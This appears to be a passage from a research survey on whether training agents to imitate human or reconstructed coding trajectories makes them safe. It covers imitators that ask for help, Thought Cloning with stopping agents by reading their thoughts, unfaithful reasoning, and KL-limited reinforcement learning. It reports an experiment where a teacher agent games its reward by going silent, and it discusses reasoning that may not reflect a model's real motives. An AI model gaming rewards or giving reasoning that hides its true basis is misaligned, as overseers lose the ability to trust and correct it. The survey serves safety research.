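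Process supervision will usually do worse on any single measure of success than training the whole system on that measure, so companies will be tempted to train that way instead. It is also doubtful that a system of a thousand understandable parts is easier to predict than one trained for a single known goal. Large human-written programs consist of understandable parts, but their failures still surprise the people who wrote them.

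### Emulating human thought

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI company Conjecture, proposes AI systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture wants to reproduce the logic of human thinking, rather than simulate neurons, in parts that engineers understand, while keeping track of any part they don't. Such a system should have roughly human abilities and fail in human ways.

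Conjecture argues that societies have long experience of human abilities and failures, and that laws and institutions presuppose both. It does not assume that people are inherently safe. As a test, it suggests that emulations should be able to replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves.

For a coding agent, the result of that test would depend on what counts as the same behaviour. In the recordings by Wang, Shao and colleagues, agents matched people in most of the main steps but few of the finer ones. A team that looked only at finished changes might not notice the replacement, though it might notice quickly if the replacement never asked what a vague request meant.

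According to a footnote in the proposal, people might trust a scanned copy of a human brain because they trust the copying, even if they can't understand the copy, whereas they might trust a cognitive emulation because they understand the finished system. Neither reason applies to a neural network trained on reconstructed trajectories, since a language model invented much of the process they describe and nobody fully understands the network.

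Readers who discussed *Cognitive Emulation* online asked for a concrete method, which Conjecture had deliberately withheld. One pointed out that making systems safe "for the same reasons" as humans requires knowing those reasons. Another noted that emulations could run very fast and in many copies, and that people have no experience of human behaviour under those conditions. A third defended the proposal, arguing that most people needn't be good models to emulate, as long as some person or group is.

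Conjecture's current description of *Cognitive Emulation* emphasises building AI from components, using language models sparingly, and automating real workflows with reliable small programs. This version depends less on imitating thoughts, but it would still benefit from accurate records of workflows, because a designer relying on reconstructed records might leave out the checks people make between visible steps.

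### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a mathematical guarantee. Their imitator considers many possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it takes the models that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator to act with whatever probability is left over:

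$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) = \min_{m \in M} m(a), \qquad q = 1 - \sum_a \min_{m \in M} m(a)$$

Here *M* is the set of plausible models, *m*(*a*) is the probability that model *m* gives to action *a*, and *q* is the probability of asking.

Suppose three plausible models of the Waitress developer give probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to editing the code that splits the headers, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 to searching elsewhere. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability any model gives it, so it edits with probability 0.5 and searches with probability 0.3. It asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. If even one plausible model gives zero probability to deleting the failing test, the imitator never deletes it on its own initiative.

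Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with high probability, events that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator in charge. However, the bound shrinks much more slowly than the original probability. They also prove that requests for help become rarer. If *q*ₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t q_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

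where |*A*| is the number of actions, *w* is the weight that the imitator initially gives to the true model of the demonstrator, and α sets how unlikely a model must be before the imitator ignores it.

In the paper's simulated example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considers about half a million models. At one point, the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%. The imitator used the lowest, 11%, although the demonstrator's real rate was 22%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client ever quit.

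The theorem doesn't explain this good result. If all the models start with equal weight, its bound for the example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum it bounds can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The example is encouraging, but the theorem is mainly informative about very long runs.

The guarantee also requires a demonstrator who is available to answer, a set of models that includes the true one, and a good choice of α. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda name the last two as the main weaknesses of their results, and acknowledge that in practice the set often won't include the true model. The developers who wrote old commits aren't available to answer, so a system trained on repositories would have to ask someone else.

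Hindsight causes another problem, because the imitator asks for help only when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do, even if it doesn't know how to do the task. In the four-file example, the demonstrator appears to the imitator to open each file a quarter of the time. After enough examples, all the plausible models give each file that probability, so the lowest probabilities for the four files add up to 1 and the imitator stops asking. It then guesses which file to open, although a person with the same information might well have asked.

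### Copying thoughts along with actions

*Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) trains an agent on what demonstrators think as well as what they do. One network writes a thought at each step, and a second chooses an action based on that thought, the task and everything the agent has observed. Training penalises errors in both the thoughts and the actions. Hu and Clune claim this makes the agent safer because people can read its thoughts, see why something is going wrong, and stop it before it carries out a dangerous plan.

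They tested this in a simple grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. After training, they declared certain actions unsafe, such as touching red objects or picking up balls, and stopped the agent whenever it announced one in its thoughts. This eliminated almost all the unsafe actions. It worked even when the forbidden action was picking up the object the task asked for. The agent also nearly always announced an action in its thoughts before taking it, including in tasks much harder than those in its training.

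A hand-written program solved each task, and fixed rules translated its internal state into thoughts such as "open red door to explore", so none of the thoughts came from people. The training data was a million such demonstrations with a little random noise. The thoughts were accurate by construction because they described the plan the program was following at that moment. The experiment is therefore a good test of what accurate thoughts can do, but it doesn't show that anyone can obtain them from people.

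Hu and Clune hope to use online videos in which people talk while they work. They acknowledge that agents could inherit human flaws, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations", and say that their method isn't a complete safety solution. Reconstructed commits are further from the ideal than the videos, because people in the videos at least speak during or near the work.

The demonstrations in Hu and Clune's early attempts were also too clean. Throughout training, the second network received correct thoughts from the data, so the agent never practised recovering from a wrong one. In tests, it kept switching between incorrect plans. Performance improved dramatically when they gradually replaced the correct thoughts with the agent's own. They found the problem by reading the agent's thoughts, which is a practical advantage of the method.

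### Whose behaviour a guarantee would cover

All these arguments refer to a demonstrator, but in reconstructed data a language model supplied many of the steps, so the demonstrator is often not a person. A guarantee of faithful imitation applies to whoever chose the actions in the data. If a language model chose them, perfect imitation makes the trained agent as safe as that model, given the same information. Under the proof by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, whatever was unlikely for the language model would stay unlikely for the trained agent, but the proof would offer no protection against things the language model often does.

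Even this weaker guarantee is hard to interpret, because demonstrations written with hindsight teach the agent an average over the outcomes it can't see. Neither the developer nor the language model has ever worked according to that average, so it has no safety record.

Language models learned from human text, so some human reasoning reaches the agent through them, probably including much ordinary knowledge about which plans are sensible. But in the comparisons with recordings, models playing people behaved differently from real people, for example by going more directly to a finished task. Anyone relying on the data's human origin would have to show that the habits relevant to safety were preserved.

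### Safe behaviour that leaves no trace

Many of those habits are hard to find in a repository. The table lists some that people would presumably want an agent to learn.

| Behaviour | What a merged change usually shows | Where a record might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what a vague request means | Code that follows the answer | Issue comments, private messages |
| Re-reading the instructions | Nothing | Screen recording |
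| Running a test or inspecting a result | The same code as without the check | Editor log, automatic test records |
| Undoing a harmful edit before committing | Nothing | Editor log |
| Dropping an approach that isn't working | Only the approach that replaced it | Editor log, replaced commits |
| Waiting for permission | The approved change, sometimes with a review | Review comments, messages |
| Giving up, or deciding not to do the task | No merged change | Closed issues, unmerged pull requests |
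| Leaving unrelated files and accounts alone | No change to them | Screen recording, which can't show whether the person considered touching them |

Selecting only merged pull requests, as *daVinci-Dev* does, widens the gap. Suppose that developers who receive vague requests start work at once 60% of the time, ask a question first 30% of the time, and decline 10% of the time. If they ask their questions in private messages, the pull requests show only developers who started work at once, and the declined requests are missing altogether. A model that imitates this data perfectly will never ask or decline, and more pull requests of the same kind won't change that.

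Public discussions preserve some of these habits. *daVinci-Dev*'s general collection includes review comments, in which people question a design or withhold approval until the author changes it. Unmerged pull requests would add examples of work that people stopped, although the author may only have lost interest. Researchers need recordings to capture the behaviours that happen before anyone writes anything down.

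A language model could also invent the missing behaviour, for example by having the imagined developer ask a question before each vague task. But it would have to guess how often developers ask and what prompts them to. An agent that asks about everything is annoying, and its users may start approving requests without reading them. The agent needs to learn when to ask, and a finished change contains little evidence about that.

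### Whether the written reasons drive the actions

Reading agents' reasoning can help make them safer only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines their actions. Changing the reasoning should change what the agent does, and the reasoning should mention the considerations that determined the action.

Hu and Clune have good evidence that changing the thoughts changes the actions. When they replaced the agent's own thoughts with those of the hand-written program, the agent solved almost every task, including ones where it had often failed. They did not test whether the thoughts were complete. The second network also sees the task and the past observations, so it could act on something that the thoughts leave out, and the thoughts could announce every action correctly without giving the reasons for it.

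Evidence from language models is less reassuring. In the mathematics experiments by Puduppully and colleagues, models often gave correct answers alongside invalid traces, so something other than the literal content of the written steps must have produced those answers. These models were small, and large coding agents may behave differently.

The writing model in *ScholaWrite* followed its stated intentions less often after training on recordings of people. Training on human activity therefore doesn't automatically make a model act on its stated intentions, although a larger model or more data might have given a better result.

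Rationales written after the fact might further weaken the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its edits. After training on many thousands of examples like the spelling correction presented as preparation for a bug fix, a model might learn to write good reasons before an edit, whether or not they led to it. People who read its reasoning would then see a justification that may not be why the model made the edit.

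The studies discussed here do not test this hypothesis directly, and it could be wrong. In a trajectory, the rationale comes before the edit and often helps to predict it, so training may teach the model to use its rationales even if a different model invented them after the edits were made. The perplexity search strengthens this link between rationale and edit by design.

A direct test would need developers who think aloud while fixing bugs. Researchers would train one model on the developers' edits paired with their spoken thoughts, and another on the same edits paired with rationales of the same length that a language model wrote from the finished changes. Both models would then attempt new tasks, some with a misleading suggestion about the cause of the bug. If the suggestion changed which file a model opened, the researchers would check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned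 the suggestion. If the hypothesis is right, the model trained on rationales written afterward would mention it less often.

### What faithful human data would still lack

Perfect recordings would solve many of these problems, but they would also contain people's bad habits. The developers CodingTracker recorded often changed a test before it passed, and they committed a lot of code they had not tested since changing it. An agent that imitated them would do the same, perhaps thousands of times a day. Hu and Clune argue that raising AI safety to the level of a flawed human would still be a major advance. Their argument is reasonable for an agent with a person's workload and access, but less so for one that works much faster or controls much more.

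Human-like steps don't prove human-like motives either. Two developers might both ask before deleting data, one out of concern for the users and the other to avoid blame, and their recordings could be identical. A model that learned only the visible pattern might not ask in an unfamiliar situation where both developers would. Having people think aloud helps a little, but they aren't always right about their own motives.

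Imitation may also limit what an agent can do. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) considers a model trained to imitate a game-playing program as it improves over a million rounds. The model can learn to play like the program at any stage in the training data. But the program improved by changing its parameters, and the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Byrnes thinks the model can't reproduce that improvement using only the text or moves in its context. Similarly, a language model might imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between.

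In the essay's discussion, one reader replied that a model can write notes to itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could make it better at this. Byrnes doubts that notes are enough for a wholly new field, because a reader who lacks the basic concepts can't understand them. The disagreement remains open. Byrnes also says the argument doesn't imply that language models are unintelligent or can't reach superintelligence, since developers can add other ways of learning.

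Adding other kinds of learning after imitation weakens the safety argument, because an agent's initial resemblance to people no longer guarantees how it will act later. For example, an agent that learned Pac-Man from people who were kind to the ghosts would probably soon stop being kind if it then practised for the highest score.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Developers already add reinforcement learning to most agents, and they often try to keep the agent close to the imitative model it started from. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single choice is

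$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where π(*a*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* and β(*a*) is the probability under the imitative model. The divergence is zero if the two always agree. It becomes infinite if the agent sometimes does something to which the imitative model gives no probability at all.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why staying close to the imitator may not keep an agent close to people. A careful imitator that has seen limited data can't rule out everything that people would never do. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, since its divergence from people's behaviour is only about 0.001. An agent that always takes the harmful action has a divergence of log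 1000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from people.

One experiment tested whether an agent would exploit such gaps. The language model Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model played the teacher. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Over the whole conversation, the agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 in one version and 20 in another.

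With the larger limit, the agent learned to say almost nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With the smaller limit, the agent moved partly in the same direction. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the larger-limit agent and 84.7% with the smaller-limit agent.

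A divergence of 10 is roughly enough to make normal something the original model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data stay silent like this even that often. The experiment shows that a numerical limit can look strict and still permit behaviour unlike anything in the demonstrations. It doesn't show how often this happens in current agents, because it used an older model and a crude reward, and the theory behind it concerns an idealised predictor.

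Reconstructed data adds another step between people and the final agent. The language model that writes the trajectories resembles people to some degree, the trained model resembles those trajectories, and the final agent stays near the trained model. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the agent can be close to the trained model and still be very far from people.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose starting from the imitator that asks for help. If its assumptions hold, this imitator almost certainly never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so an agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator stays within the same divergence of the demonstrator. Such an agent can't do anything the demonstrator never does. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator in practice, and that the agent would sometimes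 have to stop and wait for a person.

### Uses that don't require a faithful copy

Reconstructed data could still make agents safer in ways that don't depend on faithful imitation. If a model learns to write a plan before each edit, its users can catch many honest mistakes by reading the plan, even if it is incomplete. For example, a plan to remove line breaks because "callers already handle" them contains a claim that a reviewer can check. The trajectories may also be a useful starting point for later training, just as training on solutions with checking and backtracking helped Llama learn from reinforcement.

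Designers can also write demonstrations of behaviour that people seldom show. An imagined developer can run the tests after every change, report its own mistakes, and ask before deleting anything, all of which real developers do less consistently. For teaching these habits, the invented parts may be more valuable than an accurate record. But the designers are then specifying how an agent ought to work, so the evidence that it is safe has to come from testing the agent, not from its resemblance to people.
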